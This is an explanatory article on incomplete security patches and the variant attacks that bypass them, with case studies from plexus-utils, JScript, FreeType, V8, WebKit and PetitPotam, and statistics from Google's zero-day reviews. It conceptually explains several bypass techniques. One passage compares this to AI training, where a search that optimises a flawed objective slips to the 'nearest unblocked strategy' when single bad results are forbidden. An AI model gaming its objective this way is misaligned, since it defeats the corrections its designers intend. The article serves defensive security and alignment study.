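# Variant attacks that bypass incomplete security patches, and what they suggest about patching AI objectives

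## What are a vulnerability, a patch and a variant?

An incomplete security patch is a correction to software or hardware that stops one known attack but leaves the flaw that made it possible. An attacker who studies the patch can often get around it by slightly changing the original attack. The altered attack exploits what security researchers call a variant, and they have documented variants in browsers, phones, operating systems and mail servers. The harm falls largely on users, who install an update and reasonably believe that the problem is fixed. Some people who work on AI safety suspect that correcting an AI system one bad behaviour at a time may fail in a similar way.

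### Flaws, attacks and repairs

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system break a security rule, written or unwritten. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, defines the term to cover violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy". Most such policies are implicit. For example, nobody writes down that a visitor to an online shop may not read the other customers' addresses. The causes CERT/CC lists include configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as well as programming errors, so a program can do exactly what its author wrote and still be vulnerable. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen further definitions. Most of them describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger, which covers accidents as well as attacks.

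An exploit is an input or a program that makes use of a vulnerability. Researchers who report a flaw usually attach a milder demonstration, called a proof of concept. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an input that triggers a specific flaw in a program. It might crash the program, or write a harmless file where no file should be. Its purpose is to convince the vendor that the flaw is real, and one working example is enough for that. But it shows only one way to trigger the flaw, and an engineer with a deadline can easily mistake it for a full description of the problem.

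A patch is a change to a system meant to remove a vulnerability. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, calls a vulnerability a "zero-day" only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that attackers can still exploit on systems without the patch.

The distinction between a zero-day and an n-day is less clear in practice, because a fix may have to pass through several companies before it reaches the user. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) describes one case. In July 2022 the researcher Man Yue Mo reported a flaw in ARM's Mali graphics processor, a component of many Android phones. ARM released a corrected driver in October. In November Google caught attackers exploiting the flaw, but Android's security bulletin did not include the fix until April 2023. During those months anyone who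 read ARM's release notes could learn of the flaw, which makes it an n-day. For owners of affected phones it worked as a zero-day, because their only defence was to stop using the phone. Google says it has not settled how to count such cases.

The root cause of an attack is the mistake that makes every form of it possible, as opposed to the path that one attacker took. A variant is a vulnerability closely related to an earlier one, such as the same flaw reached by another path or the same mistake in other code. A regression is the return of a fixed flaw because a later change undid the fix. A well-known example is "Zombie", a flaw in WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser. WebKit's developers fixed the flaw in 2013, undid the fix in 2016, and learned in 2022 that attackers were using it. Google includes regressions in its yearly list of variants. Attackers have little reason to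 care about the difference, but it matters to developers because a test that fails whenever the old fix disappears will prevent a regression but won't block a path that the fix never covered.

### Correct, comprehensive, complete

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Maddie Stone reviewed the zero-days that defenders had detected that year and set out the team's two-part standard for judging a patch. A correct patch leaves no way to exploit the reported vulnerability. A comprehensive patch applies the fix everywhere it is needed, so that it covers the variants too. Project Zero calls a patch complete only when it is both correct and comprehensive, and incomplete otherwise.

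A patch can be correct without being comprehensive. In September 2019 Man Yue Mo reported a flaw in the code that Chrome uses on Android to play copy-protected media. One component kept a pointer to memory that the program had released, which can let an attacker control what the program finds there. Seven months later, someone reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw in a neighbouring component. Stone describes it as essentially the same bug, reached by a different sequence of steps. A perfect repair of the component Mo had named would have been correct but not comprehensive, because the neighbouring component contained the same mistake.

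Stone criticizes vendors for often blocking only the path used in the proof of concept, although a single vulnerability can commonly be triggered in several ways and reached by several routes. She also faults researchers for reporting bugs and then failing to check how the patch works or whether a related attack still works against it.

This standard is demanding, and developers can rarely show that a patch meets it because nobody has a list of all the variants of a flaw. One working bypass proves that a patch is incomplete, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the patch is comprehensive. Many patches are assumed to be complete only because nobody has examined them closely, and the one in the following example was assumed to be complete for more than nine years.

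### The archive extractor in plexus-utils

plexus-utils is a library of general-purpose Java code that runs throughout the ecosystem around Maven, a tool for building Java programs. One part of it, a class named Expand, unpacks zip archives. An archive packs many files into one and stores each under an entry name, such as `docs/readme.txt`. To unpack it, the extractor joins each entry name to the directory that the user has chosen and writes the file there.

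The entry name is the weak point because whoever made the archive chose it. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one directory". Suppose a user unpacks an archive into `/tmp/x/target` and the archive contains an entry named `../escape.txt`. The extractor writes `/tmp/x/escape.txt`, outside the chosen directory. By choosing a different name, an attacker could overwrite a configuration file or a program, and perhaps run code on the machine. Security researchers call this a zip slip. According to Apache Maven's *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, the security firm Snyk found the same lack of checks in a related library, plexus-archiver.

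In *plexus-utils*, a two-sentence report on Red Hat's bug tracker, Weimer (2013) pointed out that Expand had no guard against this, although people generally expect unarchiving tools to have one. That expectation is an implicit security policy of the kind CERT/CC has in mind. Weimer also proposed deleting the class, because it appeared to have no remaining users and no tests. In 2015 a maintainer closed the report as a feature request and passed it to the library's developers. In May 2016 he noted that version 3.0.24 contained a fix.

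The fix added one check. After working out where an entry would land, the program refused to write the file unless the landing path began with the target directory's path. This stops the reported attack, because `/tmp/x/escape.txt` does not begin with `/tmp/x/target`. It also stops longer chains of dots that climb further up the directory tree.

Now take an entry named `../target_EVIL/f`. It goes up one level and comes down in a different directory, a sibling of the target whose name merely extends the target's name. The 2016 check compares these two strings:

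```
/tmp/x/target
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f
```

Java's `startsWith` function compares characters without checking where each directory name ends. The lower string starts with all thirteen characters of the upper one, so the check passes and the program writes the file outside the target directory.

In November 2025 the developers replaced the check. The change, which openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025) reproduces line by line, adds a separator to the target's path before the comparison:

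```
/tmp/x/target/
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f
```

The fourteenth character is now a slash above and an underscore below, so the strings no longer match and the program rejects the entry. A file that belongs in the directory, such as `/tmp/x/target/docs/readme.txt`, has a slash in that position and still passes. Another clause allows the target directory itself, whose path doesn't end in a slash.

The 2016 check tested only whether a path began with the target's path. This was necessary for safety but not sufficient, because some paths outside the target also begin that way. With the separator added, a path that passes lies inside the directory unless it contains further instructions to climb out. For example, `/tmp/x/target/../escape.txt` begins with `/tmp/x/target/` but leads outside it. The 2025 code therefore first converts both paths to canonical form, which resolves any double dots and follows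 any links to other places on the disk. The same change added a set of tests for the class, including one that the 2016 code would have failed, which tries to write from a directory called `extract` into a sibling called `extract-evil`.

An incomplete patch can mislead people who rely on the official records. Publicly known vulnerabilities receive a number in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. The original flaw got its entry only in September 2023, and OSV's *CVE-2022-4244* (2023) lists 3.0.24 as the version that fixed it. A careful administrator who looked up the flaw that autumn would have concluded that any later version was safe, although the sibling path was still open. That path got its own number in March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 3.6.1 and 4.0.3 as the first fixed releases in the library's two current lines.

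It is less clear how dangerous the gap was. In the catalogue's own entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 8.8 out of 10 for severity and listed exploitation as "none". The bypass is narrower than the original attack because the attacker has to know or guess the name of the target directory. Iranmanesh and colleagues caution more generally that a flaw in a library does harm only where a product passes an attacker's input to it, which someone has to check case by case. The example is useful because it is clear, but it should not be treated as a disaster.

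The 2016 patch was not correct by Project Zero's standard, because an archive could still make the extractor write outside its directory. The catalogue nevertheless lists this remaining flaw as a separate vulnerability, which shows how loosely the field distinguishes a flaw that a patch missed from a new one. Iranmanesh and colleagues found the same faulty check in the official fixes of projects other than plexus-utils. A proposed correction on GitHub uses the paths `/usr/out` and `/usr/outnot` to explain to another project's maintainers what is wrong with their existing check.

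Iranmanesh and colleagues, who use plexus-utils to motivate an experiment in automated repair, distinguish two questions that developers can easily confuse: whether a patch stops the reported attack, and whether it restores the boundary that the attack crossed. Running the malicious archive again answers only the first question. The 2016 developers' patch would have passed that test. They had understood the weakness and put the check in the right place, but they got the boundary wrong.

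To test the boundary, a developer has to start from the rule the program should keep, in this case that every file lands inside the chosen directory, and then look for an entry name that passes the check but breaks the rule. Google similarly advises defenders to find the true root cause, look for the same bug in other places and for other paths to it, and then compare the patch with the root cause to see whether it can still be bypassed. Developers can do all of this without waiting for a second attack. Weimer's suggestion to delete the class would have made this testing unnecessary, since it closes the sibling path along with the one he reported.

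People who study AI objectives cite this pattern because many AI systems come out of a search, in which a training process or a planner looks for whatever scores highest on an objective, the measure its designers have chosen. If the objective is flawed and the designers forbid each bad result as it appears, the search may move to the closest option the prohibition does not cover, known as the nearest unblocked strategy. Somebody had to think of the directory called `target_EVIL`, but the worry is that a strong enough search would find its equivalent without anyone intending it.

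## How does a patch leave a variant open?

The plexus-utils patch failed because its boundary was slightly wrong. Other patches have set the right boundary but applied it too late, or fixed one part of a program while the same mistake remained in another. Occasionally developers have fixed a flaw completely, and a colleague has unknowingly removed the fix years later. Distinguishing these failures is useful because different tests catch them, although some patches fail in more than one way.

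### Blocking only the demonstrated path

JScript is an old JavaScript engine that Microsoft left enabled by default in Internet Explorer 11. Between December 2018 and January 2020, attackers exploited four flaws in it, and Google's Threat Analysis Group attributed all four exploits to the same actor. All four flaws involved the same mistake in how JScript manages memory.

JScript's garbage collector reclaims memory from variables that are no longer in use. To do this safely, it has to track every variable that a script can still reach. It did not track all of them, so it could reclaim a variable's memory while a script still held a reference to it. An attacker who then puts their own data in that memory can make the engine treat the data as the old variable.

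The attacks relied on callbacks, which are functions that a script supplies and the engine runs in the middle of another operation. For example, a script that asks the engine to sort a list can supply the function that compares two items. The attacker's function instead stores a reference in a place that the collector does not track, deletes all the other references, sets off the collector and then uses the stored reference. Some of the triggers that Stone gives for the successive flaws differ by only a line or two.

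| Date | Variable the collector did not track | Operation that ran the callback | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | The object on which the function was called | Checking an object's prototype | Yes |
| September 2019 | The list of the function's arguments | Sorting | Yes |
| November 2019 | The list of the function's arguments | Sorting, or converting an object to JSON text | Yes |
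| January 2020 | An argument referred to by its name | Sorting | Yes |
| April 2020 | A temporary piece of text | Adding two objects together | Microsoft first said yes, then no |

After the September 2019 patch, the proof of concept for the flaw it was meant to fix still worked. Microsoft's November patch fixed that, and also blocked the JSON route. In January attackers sorted a list again, this time with a function that referred to its arguments by name instead of through the arguments list. They used the same exploitation method each time, so they could fit a new flaw into an attack they had already built. Each patch dealt with particular variables in particular callbacks, and none of the first four made the collector track everything that a script could reach.

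A similar thing happened with splwow64, a Windows program that runs when a 32-bit application prints. Internet Explorer ran with few privileges, so an attacker who took over the browser could do only limited damage. Splwow64 ran with more, and it accepted messages from the browser. One type of message made it copy a block of memory, using the source, destination and length given in the message. An attacker who controlled the browser could therefore write whatever they liked into splwow64's memory.

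Attackers exploited this in 2019 with message type 0x75 and in 2020 with type 0x6D. The three values sat at different positions in the message, but the attack was otherwise the same. After Microsoft's June 2020 patch, the sender had to supply offsets, or distances from a starting point, instead of memory addresses. Attackers had to write the message differently, but they could still choose any offset and so control where the copy landed. Microsoft received a report of the problem, with a working trigger, that September. Its next patch, in January 2021, checked that every copy stayed within the message's buffer. That rule covers both message types and both ways of stating a location, and a developer could have written it in 2019.

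This habit extends beyond old Microsoft code. Stone (2022) reviews the zero-days from the first half of that year and describes one flaw in Windows' win32k component and another in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. In both cases, the developers had blocked the route that the proof of concept took, but attackers reached the original flaw by a different route.

### Checking at the wrong point

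Chrome uses FreeType, a library for drawing text. A font can contain small PNG images. To load one, FreeType reads the width and height from the image's header, calculates how much memory the image needs, allocates a buffer of that size and copies the image in. If the buffer is too small, the copy overwrites the memory just past its end.

In November 2014 Mateusz Jurczyk of Project Zero reported one way to make this happen. With large enough dimensions, the calculated size was too big for the variable that held it and wrapped round to a small number, so FreeType set aside too little memory. The developers then added a check, just before the calculation, that rejected any picture more than 32,767 pixels wide or high.

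The limit was reasonable, but FreeType checked the dimensions only after copying them from the header's 32-bit fields into 16-bit fields, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. A larger number is reduced to its remainder after division by 65,536, so a width of 65,546 becomes 10. Because 10 is within the limit, the check accepts the picture, and FreeType sets aside memory for a picture ten pixels wide. It then uses the original width from the header when it copies the picture.

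Attackers were exploiting this flaw in 2020, as part of a set of attacks on iPhone, Android and Windows users that Project Zero discovered that October. The fix moved the old check up a few lines and applied it to the numbers in the header. Stone points out that putting the check there in 2014 would have prevented both attacks.

In a more recent case, from December 2025, the hacking group APT28, also known as Fancy Bear, used a doctored Windows shortcut, a small file that points to another file or program, against targets in Ukraine and several EU countries. The shortcut pointed to what looked like a Windows Control Panel item but was a program on the attackers' own server. Windows SmartScreen checks a program's signature and origin before allowing it to run, but the code that launched Control Panel items did not trigger this check, so Windows loaded the attackers' program. In February 2026,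 Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-21510, by making the launch code trigger the check.

Researchers at the security firm Akamai tested this fix and found that SmartScreen now blocked the program, but the victim's computer still contacted the attackers' server (Dahan, 2026, *A Shortcut to Coercion*). When a user opens a folder, Windows Explorer draws an icon for each file in it. To find the icon for this shortcut, Explorer first checks whether the Control Panel item exists. The item's address is on the attackers' server, so Windows connects to that server and tries to log in automatically. This sends a value derived from the user's password, which the attackers can try to crack or relay to another machine to log in as that user. The connection happens as soon as Explorer displays the folder, even if the user never clicks the shortcut, whereas the SmartScreen check happens at the end of the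 launch process.

It is debatable whether the February patch failed or whether this was a second flaw. The patch stopped Windows from running an untrusted program unchecked, but it didn't stop Windows from sending a user's credentials to any server named in a file. Dahan calls the patch incomplete, which I think is fair in the sense that both attacks begin with Windows following an unchecked address in the same shortcut. But a developer who tested only whether the malicious program still ran would have had no reason to look at icons.

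Microsoft patched the remaining flaw, CVE-2026-32202, on 14 April 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA, Microsoft warn of active exploitation of Windows Shell vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026) reports that Microsoft did not mark the flaw as exploited at the time, and that confirmation of attacks came more than two weeks later. The April patch may also be incomplete. It checks whether a shortcut comes from a trusted location before fetching its icon, but according to 0patch's *Broken official patches for Windows Shell Spoofing Vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026), the surrounding code lets a malicious shortcut avoid the check on Windows 10, an older release of Windows 11 and server editions from 2012 to 2022. This was still true with the June 2026 updates installed. 0patch sells patches that compete with Microsoft's, so it has an interest in the finding, but it tested the official patch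 with a proof of concept and reports that the patch works well on the newest versions of Windows.

### Checking for too few values

IOMobileFrameBuffer is a component of Apple's operating systems that handles memory for the display. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in it that let data overflow a buffer when a size was too large. Apple added a check that set an upper limit on the size. Stone reports that the check had no lower limit, and attackers exploited the component again in 2022. Programmers easily make this mistake because they think of a size as starting at zero. But many programs store sizes in a form that allows negative numbers, and code elsewhere may read the same bits as an enormous positive number.

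Apple warned that a malicious application might use the flaw to run code with the privileges of the kernel, the core of the operating system, in a notice reproduced in Rapid7's *OS X update for IOMobileFrameBuffer (CVE-2022-22587)* (2022). Apple described the repair only as "improved input validation", so outsiders could not tell from those words whether the new validation covered both ends of the range.

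A flaw in Chrome shows how difficult it can be to list the dangerous values. Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, speeds up frequently run code by predicting which values each variable can hold. If V8 predicts that a variable used to pick an item from a list of three will always be 0, 1 or 2, it can leave out the check that the variable stays within the list. If the prediction is wrong, the program may read or write memory beyond the list.

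The flaw was in the predictions for loop variables, which change by some increment each time a loop repeats. V8 used a special prediction method when the starting value and the increment were both integers, and its definition of an integer included plus and minus infinity. Adding those two gives NaN ("not a number"), which the definition did not include. So a loop that started at minus infinity and added plus infinity produced a value that the prediction had excluded. Glazunov (2021) traces how an attacker used this discrepancy to create an array that V8 treated as much longer than the memory behind it.

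Soyeon Park and Wen Xu reported the flaw to Chrome in November 2019, without knowing that anyone was exploiting it. They found it by fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The V8 team first rated it minor, because the proof of concept caused only a controlled crash, and later raised the rating to high. The team's patch added the starting value to the increment and abandoned the special method if the result could be NaN.

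That test covers the first pass through the loop, but the increment can change on later passes. For example, a loop can start at 0 with an increment of minus infinity. After one pass the variable is minus infinity, which V8 allows. If the code inside the loop then switches the increment to plus infinity, the next pass produces NaN. An attacker had to change only a couple of lines to make the old exploit work again. The proof of concept that Park and Xu had submitted also changed its increment inside the loop, so the developers had an example of what their patch overlooked.

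Glazunov found the gap in February 2020, when he obtained an exploit for the original flaw and examined the patch. The second patch abandoned the special method whenever the increment could be infinite. This dealt with NaN, but the developers created another flaw when they rearranged the code. V8 already had a rule that if the increment is always zero, the loop variable keeps the type of its starting value. The patch moved this rule above the check that the starting value was an integer. In JavaScript, subtracting zero from the text "30" gives the number 30, so V8 could now predict text where the program held a number.

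The new flaw was easier to exploit than Project Zero expected, partly because an earlier protective measure covered only one of the two kinds of instruction V8 used to check positions in an array. A researcher had already published a way to make V8 use the other. The third patch removed the faulty branch of code and extended the protection to both instructions. It also added a verifier that compares each special prediction with a more conservative one, so the developers no longer had to anticipate every unusual combination of values.

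### Leaving the same mistake in related code

More than twenty years ago, Apple and Microsoft each copied Adobe Type Manager, Adobe's code for handling fonts, and they have developed their copies separately since. The fonts this code handles contain small instructions, some of which take a given number of values from a working area of memory called the stack. In November 2014 Microsoft received a report about one such instruction. The code for that instruction did not account for a negative number of values, so a malicious font could use a negative number to read and write at arbitrary places on the stack.

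Six years later, attackers targeted iPhones through a different instruction in Apple's copy, which had the same fault. Stone is reluctant to blame Apple. Neither copy takes its updates from the other, and a flaw in one does not necessarily exist in the other. Apple's engineers would have had to notice a competitor's repair and recognize that it might concern their own product. An attacker who read about Microsoft's repair would have had an obvious reason to try the same attack on Apple's copy.

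A patch can also leave the same mistake elsewhere in the same project. In December 2019 Mozilla patched a flaw in how Firefox closes streams of cached data, where one function kept using an object that the closing routine had released. In April 2020 it patched a second flaw in the same routine, where a function a few steps higher in the chain of calls kept using a different released object. Mozilla's advisory listed the second flaw as exploited, but Stone doubts this because neither she nor Mozilla's engineers could find a way to trigger it without shutting down the process. The case is therefore better evidence of how close two flaws can be in the code than of what attackers do.

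### Losing a complete fix

WebKit's developers did nearly everything right when they first fixed the "Zombie" flaw in 2013. The flaw was in the feature that lets a web page save its state so that the back button can restore it. WebKit counts how many parts of the program are using each saved state and releases the memory when the count reaches zero. One function used the state without adding itself to the count. JavaScript on the page that ran before this function finished could replace the saved state, bringing the count to zero and leaving the function using released memory.

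Glazunov had reported this flaw too, some years before he joined Project Zero. He demonstrated one path to it, and the developers fixed that path and the others, including one through the function `loadInSameDocument`. They wrote a detailed explanation and added a test. As a further precaution, they stopped a page's JavaScript from running during the step Glazunov had used.

Stone (2022) reconstructs what happened next from WebKit's public commit history. In October 2016, a developer who was replacing WebKit's error handling also tidied up the history code, and the function that supplied the saved state stopped adding to the count. In December, another clean-up changed `loadInSameDocument`. Its callers no longer seemed to pass it a counted reference, so the developer removed the counting there too, with the note "No one was passing ownership". Stone can see how the October change made the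 December one look harmless, but she can't explain the October change. The two commits altered 40 and 95 files, and she considers it untenable to expect reviewers to work out the security effect of every line in changes that large.

The test from 2013 did not crash the vulnerable version of WebKit when Stone ran it, because it used the path that Glazunov had originally demonstrated, which the extra precaution still blocked. Stone then altered WebKit to report whenever `loadInSameDocument` ran, and found that 5 of the 80 tests for the history feature reached it. She and Glazunov eventually found another way for a page to interrupt the function. Going back to an earlier place on the same page makes the browser scroll, scrolling can move the keyboard focus, and a page may run its own code when the focus moves. The 2013 developers had repaired more paths than they tested, so no test failed when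 the repair to an untested path was lost.

PetitPotam is an attack tool released in the summer of 2021. Microsoft issued several narrow patches against it, but a later regression apparently made the attack possible again. The tool sends a command through a channel known as a named pipe to the Windows service that manages encrypted files. The command makes the server try to open a file at an address the attacker chooses. The server then contacts the attacker's machine and tries to log in, much as in the 2026 shortcut attack. Combined with other steps, this could give an outsider control of an organization's whole Windows network.

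Microsoft's first patch, in August 2021, blocked one function of that service on one pipe. Rapid7's *Dropping Files on a Domain Controller Using CVE-2021-43893* (2022) explains that this was inadequate because other functions of the service also accept a file address, and attackers can reach the service through other pipes, although one of these requires an account on the network. Kolsek (2021), in *Free Micropatches for "PetitPotam" (CVE-2021-36942)*, likewise found that the patch stopped attackers without an account but not every attack by someone who had one. In December 2021 Microsoft added code to check that the address was local, but the code did this by opening the address, which was enough to make the server contact the attacker and log in.

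In January and March 2022, Raphael John, who worked for a printing company in the Bertelsmann group, noticed that the original PetitPotam attack was working again, against servers he was testing. Action1's *How to Fix Windows LSA Spoofing Vulnerability* quotes him as calling the discovery "a lucky accident". Microsoft issued another patch that May. Vumetric's *New Windows PetitPotam NTLM Relay attack vector fixed in May updates* (2022) says the patch closed the route through the original function but left others open.

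The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Windows LSA Spoofing Vulnerability* (2022) describes the flaw as a new form of the attack, while Stone lists it as a regression. The details support Stone's classification, because the flaw again let an attacker without an account force a login, and the May patch had to block the same function that Microsoft had disabled the previous August. Stone does not identify the change that reopened it.

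Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a fix never worked or was later lost. Security Affairs' *Chaotic Eclipse discloses MiniPlasma zero-day* reports a Windows flaw suggesting that a fix from 2020 was missing or undone. According to Patch Day Alert (2026), an anonymous site that deserves some caution, exploit code from 2020 still worked on Windows in 2026. The site offers three explanations: the fix was incomplete from the start, a later version of Windows undid it, or someone at Microsoft deliberately removed it.

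### Incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel

These cases come mostly from attacks that somebody caught, so they are a poor guide to how developers go wrong in general. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead looked for failed repairs in a single project, the Linux kernel. Such repairs are hard to collect automatically because a vulnerability's catalogue entry links to the patch meant to fix it but not to any later correction. The researchers searched 17 bug trackers, mailing lists and vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect", then read through the results by hand and found 26 cases.

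In 11 of these cases, the first patch did not repair all the affected code, which Project Zero would call a failure to be comprehensive. In the other 15, the patch either did not properly repair the flaw or introduced a new one. Most of the patches were small. The first patch added about 33 lines on average and the correction about 26, so size does not explain most of the errors.

Liu and colleagues identify three root causes of incomplete patches. One is that the symptoms of a crash misled the developer. In 2015, for example, a developer tried to fix a crash caused by an empty pointer, a reference that leads nowhere. The later correction added a lock, which stops two parts of the kernel from interfering with each other's data, so the empty pointer was probably a symptom of bad timing. In 2017 a developer dealt with another crash by removing the line that deliberately caused it, and the kernel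 then released the same piece of memory twice.

Other developers understood the flaw but overlooked similar code elsewhere. One patch corrected a mistake in several of the kernel's file systems but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. In another case, the main kernel had the fix, but nobody had added it to one release of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The shared font code at Apple and Microsoft is a commercial example of the same problem.

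The third cause is an error in the repair itself. In a mistake similar to FreeType's, one patch added a necessary check after a point where the program could leave the loop, so the program sometimes skipped the check. Another patch created new data structures and did not release all of them, which let an attacker exhaust the system's resources. A third patch was supposed to clear two unused fields so that they would not reveal leftover data from memory, but the developer cleared the first field twice and never cleared the second.

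That last slip went uncorrected for 1,564 days, more than four years. Most corrections came 50 to 200 days after the first patch, and a few came the same day. These figures give the time between the two patches, not how long attackers knew about a gap or whether any attacker used it.

Liu and colleagues also report that incomplete fixes have become rarer since 2010 and are corrected sooner, which they take as a sign of more careful patching and easier detection. The evidence for this is weak. They finished their work in August 2022, so a faulty patch from 2020 could enter the sample only if someone had corrected it within about two years, while a patch from 2005 could have been corrected at any time in seventeen years. The sample would therefore contain fewer cases and shorter delays for recent years even if developers had not improved at all.

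The sample also includes only failures that someone noticed and described in the right words, and people don't use those words consistently. The researchers found at least one patch that its public description called incomplete but that was incorrect by their definitions. Many kernel security fixes never receive a catalogue number. When the same team later compared patches by their code, they found a case that a keyword search would have missed. The maintainers had completed an earlier security fix through an ordinary bug fix and never recorded it as a vulnerability.

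## How common are variants among exploited vulnerabilities?

The 26 kernel cases that Liu and colleagues collected show how fixes go wrong but not how often. Researchers who studied flaws that attackers had exploited estimate that 25% to 50% were variants of earlier ones, while those who studied all the security patches in a large collection estimate that about 3% to 7% were incomplete. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, but they are easy to confuse.

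### Google's counts

The first kind of figure comes mainly from Google, which keeps a list of zero-days that somebody has caught attackers using.

| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants | Share | Variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% | 2 |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% | 4 |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% | 8 |

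Stone also lists three flaws exploited in 2020 that vendors did not fix properly at the first attempt: the JScript flaw, the splwow64 flaw and the Chrome flaw involving infinity. The first two are also among the six variants, so the two lists cover seven flaws in total. The six variants are listed because they resemble earlier flaws, and these three because their own patches were incomplete.

The figure for early 2022 overstated the share of variants for the whole year. Between mid-June and December, Google added 23 flaws to its count of zero-days and eight to its count of variants, a share of about 35%. Even that may be too high for those months, since some of the eight could be zero-days Google had already counted and only later recognized as variants.

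The most worrying part of the 2022 count is the eight variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited. They make up 19.5% of the total, which Google rounds to "more than 20%". A vendor that catches a zero-day in use learns which flaw attackers used and how they exploited it. In these eight cases, attackers still managed to exploit a similar flaw, usually within about a year.

Stone concludes that vendors could potentially have avoided one in four of the 2020 zero-days by investigating and patching more thoroughly. In Stone's review of early 2022, the proportion is at least half. It is plausible that better patching would have prevented these exploits, but less plausible that it would have prevented the attacks, because a spy agency that finds one variant closed may use a different flaw or send a convincing email instead. Stone's stated aim is only to make attackers start from scratch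 each time, with a new vulnerability, an unfamiliar part of the system and a new method of exploitation. The share of variants measures how often attackers avoided that work.

### Deciding what is a variant

There is no definitive test for whether one flaw is a variant of another, and Google's list for 2022 includes several kinds of relationship. Two of the 17 entries are regressions, the WebKit "Zombie" flaw and PetitPotam. Google traces a Firefox flaw to a crash that Mozilla's developers found by fuzzing and fixed in 2021, and a WebKit flaw to a bug from 2016 that was found when a test failed. A stricter reviewer might not count either the crash or the 2016 bug as a previously reported vulnerability. Another two entries are the two halves of ProxyNotShell, a single attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail server, so one attack adds two to both the number of variants and the total.

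Two of the eight repeats of exploited zero-days were identified only when reviewers reassessed flaws that Stone had already classified. In June 2022 Stone described a flaw in Google's Pixel phones as the same bug that Linux developers had dealt with in another part of the kernel. A year later Google traced it to a flaw in ARM's Mali graphics driver that attackers had exploited in 2021. The Pixel flaw was a variant on both accounts, but only the second made it a repeat of an exploited zero-day. Stone and Google named the same ancestor for the 2022 flaw in Confluence, a program that companies use for shared documents, but only the later list marks that ancestor as an exploited zero-day.

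The 2020 figure is just as sensitive to individual judgements. Without the Firefox flaw, which Stone doubts was exploited, the count is 5 of 23, or 22%. It falls to 4 of 23, or 17%, if we also stop counting the flaw in Apple's font code as a variant. The number of missed variants is harder to estimate, because there is no record of the resemblances reviewers failed to notice. This is presumably why Stone wrote "at least nine" in 2022.

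### Has the share risen?

Google says that the proportion of variants has continued to rise since 2020, and offers four possible reasons:

- Defenders have become better at recognizing variants.
- Defenders have become better at detecting attacks that use variants.
- Attackers are exploiting more variants.
- Vendors are fixing flaws less comprehensively, which leaves more variants to exploit.

Either of the first two could raise the figure even if attackers and vendors behaved the same as before. Google thinks the answer is probably a combination of all four, which is reasonable, but its data cannot show how much each contributes.

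The numbers are also very small. If Stone had classed four more of the 2020 zero-days as variants, the share that year would have been 10 of 24, or 42%, and there would be no rise. The counts are therefore weak evidence of a trend, though they are decent evidence that variants made up a substantial part of the zero-days defenders caught.

We know much less about the attacks that nobody caught. Stone acknowledges that defenders miss some exploited zero-days and find others late. The misses are unlikely to be random. An analyst who has taken apart one exploit knows what a similar one looks like, so variants may be easier to catch than new flaws. Attacks that need no click from the victim are especially hard to detect. They often target the code that handles incoming messages or calls, they may finish before the phone shows any notification, and they usually leave no malicious website to examine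 afterwards. Google knew that several groups were using such attacks in 2022, but nobody publicly disclosed catching one that year. We don't know whether those groups relied on variants more or less than others did.

### Newer totals and older shares

Google has since raised the totals behind these percentages. Stone and Sadowski (2024) counted 97 zero-days for 2023 in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, the first annual review that Google's Threat Analysis Group prepared with Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. They put the total for 2021 at 106, up from Google's earlier count of 69. TechRadar's *Google reveals the nastiest zero-days it tracked this year* gives the new total for 2022 as 62 instead of 41, which is consistent with Stone and Sadowski's statement that the 2023 total was more than 50% higher than the 2022 total.

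The 17 variants from 2022 make up 41% of the old total of 41, but only 27% of the new total of 62. The 27% figure assumes that the 62 include the original 41 and that none of the 21 additions was a variant. If all 21 were variants, the share would be 61%. The true share is between 27% and 61%, and narrowing that range would require examining the 21 additions.

The most recent review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 zero-days for 2025, 78 for 2024 and a revised 100 for 2023, but doesn't give the share that were variants. Some of its cases look like possible variants. For example, it describes three flaws in the handling of DNG files, a format for unprocessed photographs, that "share identical exploitation conditions". Attackers used at least two of them as zero-days. The review doesn't specify whether one flaw descends from another or whether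 an earlier patch should have covered them all.

The 2022 percentage is not a reliable guide to these later totals, because attackers' targets have shifted. Browsers and their engines accounted for 7 of the 17 variants in 2022. In 2025, browsers accounted for fewer than one in ten of the 90 zero-days, while business software and equipment accounted for 43. Vendors of firewalls and office servers may patch better or worse than browser developers, but the 2022 sample contains too few of those vendors' products to tell.

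### How many patches are incomplete?

The second kind of figure is based on patches, whether or not anyone attacked the flaws they were meant to fix. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, estimated that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete. They started with 3,094 vulnerabilities in open-source projects for which the US National Vulnerability Database linked to the commit, or recorded code change, that fixed the flaw. They then searched each project's history for other commits that mentioned the same vulnerability or the first fix.

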